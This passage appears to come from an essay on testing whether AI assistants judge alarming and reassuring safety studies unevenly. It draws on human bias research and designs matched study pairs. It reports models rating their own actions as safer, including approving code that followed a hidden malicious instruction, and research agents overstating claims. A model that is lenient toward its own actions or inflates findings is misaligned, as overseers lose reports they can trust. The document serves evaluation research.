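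However, the polarisation has held up less well than the biased ratings. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on two controversial issues. They observed polarisation on capital punishment in the attitude change that people reported, which is a weaker measure than comparing their attitudes before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, which revisits the 1979 experiment, concludes that polarisation is real but infrequent, and that some apparent polarisation comes from neutral people taking a moderate position rather than from moderates becoming extreme. An assistant might likewise write a lopsided review of two studies and still give a sensible probability afterwards, so a tester can't infer one from the other.

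### Imagining the opposite result

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston reran the capital punishment experiment with new instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The first instruction did not help, but the second removed most or all of the difference between how students rated studies that supported their views and studies that opposed them.

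One reason may be that people who read unevenly don't notice it, so when asked to be fair they see nothing to correct. Kunda (1990) reviews evidence that people motivated to be accurate put in more effort and attend to relevant information more carefully. But they may not spend that effort on the study they would otherwise have accepted. The opposite-result instruction directs them to that study by making them ask which objections they would have raised if they had disliked the finding.

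If an assistant's scrutiny gap disappears when a tester tells it to imagine the opposite result, that doesn't show the gap was a bias. In the earlier example, the unbiased reader with the 10% prior should judge the opposite result differently by 36 percentage points. An instruction that reduced this gap to zero would remove a justified difference, at least if the rating was meant as the probability that the study is reliable. The instruction is safer when the reader has to judge only the methods, such as whether the sample was large enough, because that judgment shouldn't change with the result.

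### Accepting a diagnosis

The studies above compare results that readers agree or disagree with. Ditto and Lopez (1992) came closer to comparing alarming and reassuring findings. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reproduces psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of their experiments.

The experimenters told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant wetted a test strip with saliva and watched for it to turn green. The experimenters told some that green meant they had the deficiency and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

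The experimenters measured how long people watched the strip before accepting the result. People told that an unchanged strip meant illness waited much longer than people told it meant health, and were more likely to test themselves again. Measuring behavior has an advantage over using a rating scale, because people who want to seem fair can give two studies the same score but may not think to hide how long they spent looking at each.

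The design holds the physical evidence constant more strictly than Mahoney's manuscript does, since the two groups differ only in what they believe the strip means. But it doesn't hold expectations constant. Most students presumably expected to be healthy, so they would have expected the strip to turn green if they thought green meant healthy, and not to if they thought it meant ill. An unbiased person would therefore wait longer when green meant healthy.

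Invented figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose 5% of people have the deficiency, and a strip that is going to turn green has a 90% chance of doing so each minute. A person for whom green means healthy starts out 95% sure that the strip will turn. After a minute without a change, they should still be about 66% sure that it will. A person for whom green means ill starts out 95% sure that the strip will not turn, and after the same minute should be more than 99% sure. The first person would have to wait about three and a half minutes to be equally sure that the strip won't change. This difference in waiting time doesn't depend on a wish to be healthy.

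If half of all people had the deficiency, both groups should think after one minute that there is a 9% chance of a late change, and an unbiased person would wait equally long in either group. A difference between Ditto and Lopez's groups would then be hard to explain by prior beliefs. A second solution is to have the strip watched by a stranger who has the same beliefs about the deficiency and the test but no stake in the result. If only expectations matter, the stranger should wait as long as the participant does. Any extra waiting by the participant would suggest that wanting a good result affected how long they waited.

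The consequences of a wrong result don't obviously explain the waiting either. Someone who worries most about missing a dangerous illness has a reason to keep watching a strip that seems to show they are healthy, in case it is slow to react. The participants instead accepted the reassuring result sooner than the alarming one.

In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, one at a time, and could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. The information was unflattering. In Gilbert's account, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while people who disliked him stopped after a few. The two groups may again have had different expectations, since people often assume that someone likeable is also clever. But the experiment shows that people who stop as soon as the evidence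 supports the conclusion they want, and otherwise keep looking, will end up with a skewed collection of evidence even if they judge every item correctly.

### Scientists who rate their own field

Koehler measured the reviewers' beliefs, which Mahoney had to infer, and also varied the quality of the studies. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes how he sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics of parapsychology. Each scientist evaluated a hypothetical ganzfeld experiment, in which one person tries to send an image to another by telepathy. The experiment was either well or badly designed, for example in how it randomized the images and isolated the two people, and its result either supported telepathy or did not. Some parapsychologists received a version with no result.

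Both parapsychologists and skeptics favoured the experiments that agreed with them. The skeptics did so more strongly, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. About 74 parapsychologists (a 38% return rate) and 39 skeptics (30%) replied, so there were only about ten skeptics for each of the four main versions. Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, because the skeptics may have been more certain of their view. Koehler found in a Bayesian analysis that the pattern of ratings may be defensible, although he also gave arguments against basing scientific judgment on Bayesian reasoning.

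The scientists' written comments were less informative than their ratings. Most comments were negative, and the well-designed experiments did not get significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones. In Koehler's earlier study of graduate students, according to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, the difference in ratings did not come from harsh critiques of the reports the students disagreed with. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume that a study they agree with was done correctly, and become skeptical when they disagree. If so, reviewers may rate studies they agree with higher because they question them less.

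Reviewers can nearly always find something to criticise, and a model asked for weaknesses will usually supply some. The number of objections an assistant raises in free comments could therefore be the same for a strong study and a weak one. In Mahoney's experiment and the orthopaedic trial, the count was informative because every version contained the same known errors, which provided a common standard.

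Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, asked undergraduates and psychological scientists (graduate students and faculty) to evaluate hypothetical findings. Only the scientists could recognise weak experimental results, yet prior beliefs influenced their evaluations more than the undergraduates'. The scientists may have had stronger reasons for their beliefs, in which case some of that influence was appropriate. Still, being good at spotting weak studies is different from being even-handed, so the two need separate tests.

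### A table with its labels exchanged

An experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, replaced the open question of quality with arithmetic. They showed 1,111 American adults a table with two rows and two columns and asked which conclusion the numbers supported. In the neutral version the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
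|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In the table, 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, so people did better without it. The largest number, 223, can make the cream look effective at first glance. Exchanging the column labels reverses the result, so that the people who used the cream did better.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, with crime rising or falling instead of the rash. Liberals were more often right when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives when it was that the ban increased crime. The gap between the two groups was largest among people who were good with numbers. A Swedish study found a similar pattern with immigration and crime. Preregistered replications of the original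 experiment have since found weaker effects, and much other research finds that people with greater cognitive ability are neither more nor less prone to favour what they already believe. Kahan and colleagues' result is therefore not a good basis for predicting whether a more capable assistant will be more or less biased.

This design handles prior beliefs better than a quality rating does, because participants report what the numbers show. A person who doubts that a gun ban raises crime can still correctly report that the table shows it does, so prior beliefs can't justify a wrong answer.

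A prior can still explain the mistake. Readers who see the number 223 and reach the conclusion they expected have little reason to check it, while readers who are surprised by the conclusion may suspect they misread the table, do the division and find the right answer. People with limited time should check surprising answers first, so this could happen without any preference about guns. The experiment shows that beliefs affect where people make errors, but it doesn't show whether a motive or an expectation made them recheck the table.

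### Credulity toward hazards

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, asked people how true they thought various statements were, and found that people believed claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits. They favour the explanation that ignoring a real hazard has usually harmed people more than taking a needless precaution has. The experiments with rewards and saliva, by contrast, might suggest that people resist alarms.

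When a study compares different statements, people may believe the ones about hazards more simply because those are more plausible. *Sad, Thus True* (Hilbig, 2009) avoided this problem by wording the same statistic in two ways, and people tended to judge the negative wording truer. For example, such a statement might say that a treatment fails for 20% of patients, or that it works for 80%. The two are logically equivalent, so no prior about the treatment can justify believing one and doubting the other. The wording could carry some information, since a speaker who mentions failures may have expected fewer of them, but that is a weak reason to trust the number more.

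These results may be compatible with the others. Mahoney's reviewers saw alarming evidence about their own methods, and Ditto and Lopez's participants saw alarming evidence about their own health. The hazard statements were mostly about the world in general and didn't threaten anyone's work or self-image. Perhaps people readily accept alarming claims unless those claims are unwelcome. Language models learn from text by people who react in both ways, which is another reason not to assume, before testing, which kind of evidence a model will doubt more.

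### Measures that carry over to an assistant

Quality ratings are the easiest measure to adapt for AI assistants, and they work better there than with people. An assistant can rate both versions in separate conversations without remembering the first, whereas Mahoney had to compare 12 people with 14 others. His reviewers also barely agreed about anything. On methods their agreement was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although they had predicted 0.69. A tester can put the same request to an assistant hundreds of times and average out the variation. Because the answers all come from one model, the average is precise for that model but doesn't show how others would respond.

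Planted errors also transfer well, as long as they are hard enough to catch. If an assistant catches every error in both versions, as Opus 5 did with the flawed datasets, the measure can't reveal a difference. An error that it catches about half the time can reveal a difference in either direction.

Waiting time is a worse measure of skepticism in AI assistants than in people, because an assistant's response time depends on server load and answer length. A tester can instead measure how much reasoning the assistant writes, how many files it opens and how many analyses it reruns before it reaches a verdict.

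Requests for more evidence are the closest equivalent of the second saliva test and of the cards about the student. A tester could offer an assistant further runs of an evaluation, one at a time, and record when it stops asking for more. If each run has a likelihood ratio of 4 in the direction of its result and the assistant should stop once it is 95% sure, an unbiased assistant with a prior of 50% for danger needs three agreeing runs, whether they are alarming or reassuring. With a prior of 10%, it needs four alarming runs but only one reassuring run. This asymmetry would look like Ditto and Lopez's result, but it would be the correct behaviour at that prior.

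## Which way models lean before they see a study

A tester who finds a scrutiny gap needs to know how likely the assistant thought danger was before it saw the study, because the justified gap depends on that prior. For the earlier study that is equally likely to be reliable or worthless, a gap of +16 percentage points is correct if the prior was 30%, but suggests bias if it was 50%.

The tester can ask the assistant for its prior, but for most safety questions nobody knows the right number to compare it with. The tester can instead ask about the same event twice, in opposite terms, and check whether the answers are consistent.

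### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday ventures, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop considering online sales. In one request, a model gives the probability that the venture succeeds. In a separate request, it reads the same scenario and gives the probability that the venture fails. The two answers should add up to 100. The benchmark's score, Skew, measures how far they miss:

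Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success that the answer about failure implies. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

The paper's abstract gives the example of a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The failure estimate implies an 85% chance of success, so Skew is 70 − 85 = −15, which counts as pessimistic. That label is odd for a model that gives failure such a low probability. The paper describes optimism in people as overestimating good outcomes and underestimating bad ones, and 15% could well be an underestimate. Skew is −15 whether the startup's real chance of success is 70%, in which case the model underestimates failure and is too optimistic, or 85%, in which case it underestimates success and is too pessimistic.

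The benchmark covered 16 models from eight providers. Fourteen leaned optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. The two pessimistic models were both from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. The scores were fairly stable. Sonnet 4.6 scored between −7.7 and −9.1 in six languages. Cho and Koshiyama also checked two models with scenarios about a stranger, the model itself or the user's friend, and the scores differed by less than two points. Sycophancy is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lean.

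When a scenario stated the base rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model repeated the figure and the offset was zero. Testers can apparently set an assistant's prior by stating it, but a test that does this can't show which way the assistant would lean if no prior were stated.

### What Skew leaves out

The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a positive Skew means only that the two answers add up to more than 100%. Suppose half of all ventures of some kind succeed. A model that answers 80% for success and 20% for failure is badly overoptimistic but has a Skew of zero. A model that answers 55% for both is off by only five points on each but has a Skew of +10.

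Cho and Koshiyama partly address this by reporting the average answer to each question for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below is not in their paper. It shows the midpoint between the model's direct estimate of success and the estimate implied by its answer about failure.

| Model | Mean P(success) | Mean P(failure) | Skew | Midpoint for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
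| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimistic, yet on average they rate failure as more likely than success. Their midpoints are slightly lower than that of Sonnet 4.6, the most pessimistic model by Skew. The six models differ by about 21 points in Skew but only about five in midpoint, so they differ mostly in how large their numbers are, not in which outcome they favour. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose score they attribute to "joint inflation, not directional optimism". Nobody knows the true success rate of invented ventures, so the midpoint can show that one model leans further than another but not which is right.

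*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the percentages that 19 models attach to opposite words such as "likely" and "unlikely". It gives the distance between each pair's sum and 100 a neutral name, the "complementarity gap". The models' sums were closer to 100 than people's were.

A habit of agreeing with whatever the question proposes could also push both answers up, but the evidence points the other way, at least for yes/no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on questions from nine tasks on legal documents and found that they leaned toward "No" in English. But a model that tends to answer "No" might still give high numbers when asked for a probability.

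The same problem affects a test of whether models can correct the tilt when warned. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to compensate. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they describe as only about a third of its Skew of +10. But the mean estimate is an average, while Skew is based on the sum of two answers. If the average covers both questions, a fall of 3.6 points (their unrounded figure) lowers the sum by about seven, so the warning removed most of the Skew. Also, a model that followed the warning exactly would lower its estimate of success and raise its estimate of failure by the same amount, which would leave Skew unchanged. The result is therefore weak evidence that the tilt resists correction.

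Cho and Koshiyama also asked seven models other kinds of question about ten scenarios. When the models rated the significance of opportunities and of risks, all seven had a strongly positive Skew. But these two ratings don't have to add up to 100, because a venture's opportunities and risks can both be large. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, six of the seven had a negative Skew, as low as −69.6. An assistant's estimate that a model is probably safe may therefore be a poor guide to whether the assistant would recommend releasing it.

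None of the scenarios concerns AI safety, and the size of the tilt varied with the subject. GPT-5.4-mini scored +9.4 on academic scenarios and +19.9 on health habits. A tester would therefore have to write new pairs, asking in separate conversations how likely a described model is to deceive its users and how likely it is not to. If an assistant answers 30% and 50%, its answers imply two different priors for deception, 30% and 50%. With the study in the opening example, those priors justify scrutiny gaps of +16 and 0 respectively, so the tester can't call any gap between 0 and +16 a bias.

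### Comparing a model's estimate with people's

Models' views can also be compared with expert opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a question from a survey of AI researchers about how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

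Whether the models lean toward alarm depends on which average the tester uses. Their median is twice the researchers' median of 5%, but their mean of 10.2% is well below the researchers' mean of 16.2%. A tester who chose the average after seeing the answers could report a lean in either direction.

Estimates also varied with the model's price, from 7.0% for a typical model among the cheapest to 13.2% among the most expensive. Single answers were noisy, so a tester who asks for a prior only once may mistake noise for a lean. Kauk measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that repeated answers separate the models perfectly, and got 0.54 for one run and 0.85 for the average of five.

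*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human experts with language models playing the role of experts, who estimated the inputs to a model of ransomware risk. On inputs that were probabilities, the language models' estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Despite this close agreement on individual inputs, the paper warns that the language models' estimates may understate total risk. In some of these estimates, AI helped less with a harder task than with an easier one, so the estimated risk did not rise steadily with difficulty, whereas it did for the human experts.

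If an assistant's prior matches those of human experts, it is within the range that informed people hold, which makes a scrutiny gap based on that prior harder to dismiss as an oddity of the model. The match doesn't show that the prior is right, because the experts may lean too.

### Favouring AI as a subject

Models also seem to favour AI over other subjects. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of startup to found. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, with an average rank of 1.2 when it did. The share was lowest for investments, at 41%, and close to 100% for study and startups. These figures don't establish a bias, because there is no correct rate at which to recommend AI. All the prompts also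 asked for the "top", "best" or most promising current options, which invites fashionable answers.

Actual salaries are on record, so Trabelsi and colleagues could check the models' estimates against them. They matched 1,002 AI jobs in American government records with 1,002 non-AI jobs in the same occupation, industry, state, year and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the non-AI jobs. In another test, the researchers swapped only the job titles in 495 pairs, and the AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%.

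Some increase is reasonable, because a job title helps predict pay. In those 495 pairs, the AI jobs actually paid only 2.7% more. The models' increase exceeded that premium by about 7%, and that excess is the evidence of bias. A tester can use the same design for safety studies by changing one label, measuring how far the estimate moves, and subtracting the change that the label justifies.

To check whether the tilt reflected enthusiasm for technology in general, Trabelsi and colleagues also compared AI degree programmes with other computing programmes. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials each programme awarded in a year, and they overestimated by about 28% more for AI programmes. All 11 models leaned toward AI in both the salary and the degree estimates.

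An assistant that overrates AI's prospects could lean either way on safety evidence. It might be slow to accept that an AI system is harmful, and so doubt alarming findings. It might also overrate what AI systems can do, believe too readily that a model can help build a weapon, and so doubt reassuring findings. A tester therefore has to measure the assistant's prior for the specific claim in the study rather than infer it from a general liking for AI.

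### Rating its own actions as safer

A lean toward reassurance appears more directly when a model judges its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the risk or correctness of code and other actions. Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when its place in the conversation implied that they had produced it than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in its input. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier account of the effect, gives the example of models that rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers forced them to click it than when they judged the click in isolation.

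Simply telling a model that it wrote the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The effect was strongest when the model had just generated the action itself, and often weak or absent when another model had generated it. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the effect.

The ratings also became less accurate. Khullar and colleagues measured how well a model's ratings separated code that passed its tests from code that failed, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.99 when the code was presented in a new conversation and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. The effect raised ratings of bad code more than ratings of good code, so correcting every rating by the same amount wouldn't fix them.

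This matters for research assistants that run an evaluation and then judge it. An assistant might rate the evaluation's methods too generously because it ran them, whatever the result. That would raise both ratings in a matched pair, so it needn't produce a scrutiny gap. But if the evaluation found that the assistant's own earlier actions were harmful, the same leniency would look like skepticism toward an alarming finding. A tester can distinguish leniency from skepticism by presenting the same material in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested ratings of actions, not of studies, so it remains open whether a model is also lenient toward a study of its own safety.

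### Where a starting lean might come from

The most direct evidence on what makes models lean concerns post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with the chat models built from them, in 11 pairs. From base to chat model, skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Since the two models in a pair share their architecture and original training, post-training probably caused the change.

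The change was not always an improvement. The largest Qwen pair went from +16.1 to almost exactly zero, but the smallest went from −12.4 to −21.4. Base models are also hard to test because they aren't trained to answer questions in a set format. About 40% of the answers from the two largest Llama base models were unusable. Because Skew is a sum, the comparison shows that post-training changes how well the two answers fit together, but not whether a preference for good outcomes is involved. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness, while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness.

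Studies of other biases disagree about how much post-training contributes. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examined geopolitical preferences in seven model families and found that post-training moved six of them toward the developer's country or region, while the base models were often much more neutral. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked biases across training stages and attributed much of what it calls deep bias to the original training, while a shallower kind grew at every later stage. The answer may depend on the bias, so neither result settles where a lean on safety questions would come from.

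The training text could also supply the lean directly. Kauk thinks the models' 10% probably reflects published surveys, human writing and choices made in post-training. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, which fits this idea but doesn't test it. A test would require training a model without the published estimates. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that pro-AI bias comes from public enthusiasm, the models' identity as AI assistants and training on human approval, but they don't test any of these explanations. The cause of self-attribution bias is unknown.

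Models may also expect too much success because scientists seldom publish failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of papers in a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, it estimates these at roughly 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 points. Both papers document a skewed literature, but neither measures whether it skews models' expectations. Lee proposes an experiment in which models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available at the start, but has not run it.

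Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't predict a single direction for safety research. A null result is reassuring when a study looks for deception and finds none, but alarming when a study tests a safeguard and finds that it doesn't work. If both kinds of null result go unpublished, a model trained on the remaining studies would expect deception too often and trust safeguards too much. The same assistant could then doubt reassuring findings about models and alarming findings about the methods for controlling them. A tester who pooled the two kinds of study might see the gaps cancel and conclude that the assistant had no lean.

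## Matched pairs of studies read by an assistant

After measuring an assistant's prior, a tester can give it matched pairs of study reports that differ only in the direction of the result. These pairs are hard to write because a small difference in the evidence can lead even an unbiased reader to scrutinize one report more than the other.

### Writing one pair

Suppose an invented report says that a company trained a language model on transcripts of customer-service calls. Researchers asked the model 500 questions before the training and 500 after, and counted 100 deceptive answers in one set and 60 in the other. The tester makes two versions of the report by swapping the labels "before training" and "after training".

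| | Alarming version | Reassuring version |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 60 of 500 (12%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Deceptive answers after training | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| Change in percentage points | +8 | −8 |
| 95% confidence interval | +3.5 to +12.5 | −12.5 to −3.5 |

Both versions have the same sample, effect size and interval width, and their wording has to match too. If the wording in one version is "increased deceptive answers by 8 percentage points", the only change in the other should be from "increased" to "decreased". Neither version should contain an evaluative word such as "worryingly" or "encouragingly".

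The claim at issue is that the training makes the model more deceptive. The claim can't be that the model deceives its users, because it does so in both versions of the study. The question also can't be whether the trained model is safe to release, because the model gives deceptive answers 20% of the time in one version and 12% in the other, which would give an assistant a good reason to answer differently.

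The kind of training affects the prior. If the company had trained the model to be honest, most readers would expect deception to fall, and they could rightly trust the reassuring version more. Training on customer-service transcripts might raise or lower deception, so a prior near 50% is reasonable. The tester should still ask for the assistant's prior in a separate conversation.

The two versions are also equally strong evidence. Taken at face value, each is nearly conclusive, because the counts are more than 30 billion times as probable if the true rates match the observed ones as if those rates were reversed. A reader's doubt is therefore mostly about whether the study is sound. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the study is sound and gets the direction right, and a 50% chance that it is worthless and equally likely to come out either way. The alarming result then has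 a probability of 75% if the training increases deception and 25% if the training decreases it, so this result triples the odds of an increase. The reassuring result divides those odds by three.

### Why a detected hazard and a null result don't match

A study that detected a hazard and one that found nothing make a poor matched pair because the two results are rarely equally strong evidence, though many safety evaluations report their results in that form. For example, a test might flag 80% of hazardous models (its sensitivity) and clear 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). A positive result then multiplies the odds of a hazard by 80/5 = 16, while a negative result divides them by 95/20 = 4.75. An unbiased reader who starts at a 50% probability of a hazard should move to 94% after the positive result and to 17% after the negative one.

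An assistant is therefore right to find the negative result less convincing, but a tester might mistake this for a bias toward alarms. If the sensitivity were 95% and the specificity 80%, the factors would be swapped, and the same mistake would suggest a bias against alarms.

Positive and negative results shift the odds by equal factors when a test's sensitivity equals its specificity. At 90% for both, a positive result multiplies the odds by nine and a negative one divides them by nine. This works only if the report states the error rates and the assistant treats them as accurate. A before-and-after comparison depends less on the error rates. If the procedure misses a third of all deceptive answers, it does so in both sets, and swapping the "before" and "after" labels still reverses the result exactly.

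### Keeping out other differences

An assistant might distrust reported increases of any kind. The tester can check for this by writing half the pairs in terms of honest answers. A fall from 440 honest answers to 400 is the same alarming result as a rise from 60 deceptive answers to 100. The tester can also add pairs with a harmless outcome, such as how many answers contain a semicolon. If the assistant rates a rise in semicolons 3 points lower than a fall, then 3 points of its gap on deception may be unrelated to danger. A version that calls the two sets "condition A" and "condition B" gives another baseline, because the assistant can't tell which result is alarming.

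The two versions should also match in tone. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of research and peer review by language models, found that model reviewers undervalued critical papers by human authors and overrated papers by other models. It traced these biases to preferences for certain linguistic features and to the framing of critical discussion. If real alarming studies are more critical in tone than real reassuring ones, comparing them would not separate the effect of tone from the effect of whether a study is alarming or reassuring. One author should therefore write both versions from the same template.

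A language model can make the swaps, but someone has to check them. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini replace the name of a treatment throughout each medical question and its evidence. They inspected 50 samples of each kind of replacement and every item that involved a toxic substance. They left out three toxic items because the model had refused to write the text. A model might also refuse to write some alarming safety reports, and the tester would then have to drop the matching reassuring reports.

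Both versions should name the same source, but that may not remove the source's influence, because its effect can depend on what the text says. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten attributions. Without a named source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, by about 6% for DeepSeek Reasoner. That model gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its output gave the reason that a Chinese person would be expected not to support independence.

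The same can happen with safety findings, sometimes for good reasons. If both versions named the developer as the source, an unbiased reader would scrutinize the reassuring one more, producing a negative scrutiny gap, because the developer has a motive to hold back alarming results. The safest choice is to name a tester with no stake in either result, or to name no source.

Each version needs its own conversation, so that the assistant can't compare the two or aim for consistent ratings. Separate conversations also keep the assistant from using material from one report when it rates another. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), a model asked about one paper drew on the abstract of another in the same batch. The tester should list the "before" figures first in half the items and the "after" figures first in the rest. Otherwise the larger number always appears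 in the same position when the result is alarming.

### Result-blind ratings and planted flaws

A result-blind rating is a rating of a study's methods made without seeing its result. The tester gives the assistant the report without its results in one conversation, and each of the two complete versions in a separate conversation. Suppose the blind rating is 65 out of 100, the reassuring version gets 70, and the alarming version gets 50. The gap is then +20 points, of which 5 are extra trust in the reassuring result and 15 are extra doubt about the alarming one. Mahoney's reviewers who saw no results served the same purpose.

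The blind version has to look complete. If the assistant marks it down for having no results section, the blind rating will be too low, and the tester will underestimate how much the assistant doubts the alarming result. The tester can avoid this by presenting the text as a plan for a study that hasn't started, as long as all three versions describe the same methods.

The question must also be the same for both versions, and its wording determines whether a gap between the answers is justified. An unbiased reader may give the two versions different answers to "How likely is it that this finding is correct?" but should give them the same answer to "How sound is the design described here?", whatever their prior. Asking both questions in separate conversations shows whether the assistant distinguishes between them. If it also rates the design lower in the alarming version, it is letting the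 result affect its judgment of a design that is the same in both.

Planted flaws have to damage both versions equally. Suppose the report mentions that the questions asked after training were more likely to tempt the model to deceive than those asked before. This is a serious flaw in the alarming version, because the questions alone could explain the increase in deception, but it strengthens the reassuring version, where deception fell despite the more tempting questions. An assistant that objects only to the alarming version is therefore reading well. Better flaws are a total that doesn't add up, a missing description of how the graders defined deception, or 40 questions that appear twice in each set.

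Planted flaws can also show whether the assistant used the methods section. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, a model's answer about a paper's background and importance was essentially the same whether it had the full text or only the title and abstract. The abstract may be enough to answer that question, but the assistant would have to read past it to find a planted flaw such as duplicate questions in a test set.

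### What to record

A quality rating is the simplest outcome to measure, but models may use only a small part of the scale. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites analyses of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which reviews written entirely by language models gave ratings too compressed to distinguish good papers from bad. If an assistant rates nearly every study between 75 and 85, a strong preference may move its rating by only a few points. The tester should include some clearly good and some clearly bad studies to see how far the ratings move.

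The flaws an assistant reports can reveal differences that its ratings don't show. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes articles that human reviewers scored low but language models did not. The models often mentioned the same limits in significance and method, but in a more positive tone and without lowering the score. The orthopaedic trial with human reviewers also found a larger effect on error counts than on ratings. However, counting planted flaws requires a lot of data. If an assistant catches a flaw 60% of the time in one version and 50% of the time in the other, detecting the difference takes about 385 readings of each version.

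Hedges such as "may" or "in this small sample" show how cautiously the assistant reports a result, but a plain count of them is hard to interpret because some results need more hedging than others. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the claims in research reports with the documents that the reports cited. It scored each claim from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that the claim was materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed. About a quarter of the claims by GPT-5.6 Sol, about half of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more. The paper did not compare alarming claims with reassuring ones. In a matched pair, both results justify equally strong claims, so a tester can use a similar score to check whether the assistant overstates one more than the other.

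The tester can easily count how often the assistant asks for replication, but these requests depend on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on how much the assistant doubts the study. To reduce this problem, the tester can tell the assistant that a mistake in either direction would be equally harmful.

The grader who counts the flaws and scores the hedges in the assistant's reviews may also be biased. A grader that thinks alarms are usually false might accept a weak objection to an alarming study but reject the same objection to the matching reassuring study. Before grading, the tester can replace words such as "increase" and "decrease" in the reviews with neutral ones, then ask the grader to guess the direction of each result. If the grader guesses correctly more often than chance, the reviews still reveal the direction and the grading isn't blind.

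The tester should also record refusals. If an assistant declines to rate 10% of the alarming versions and none of the reassuring ones, analyzing only the ratings it gave could hide a real asymmetry or create a false one.

### How many pairs to use

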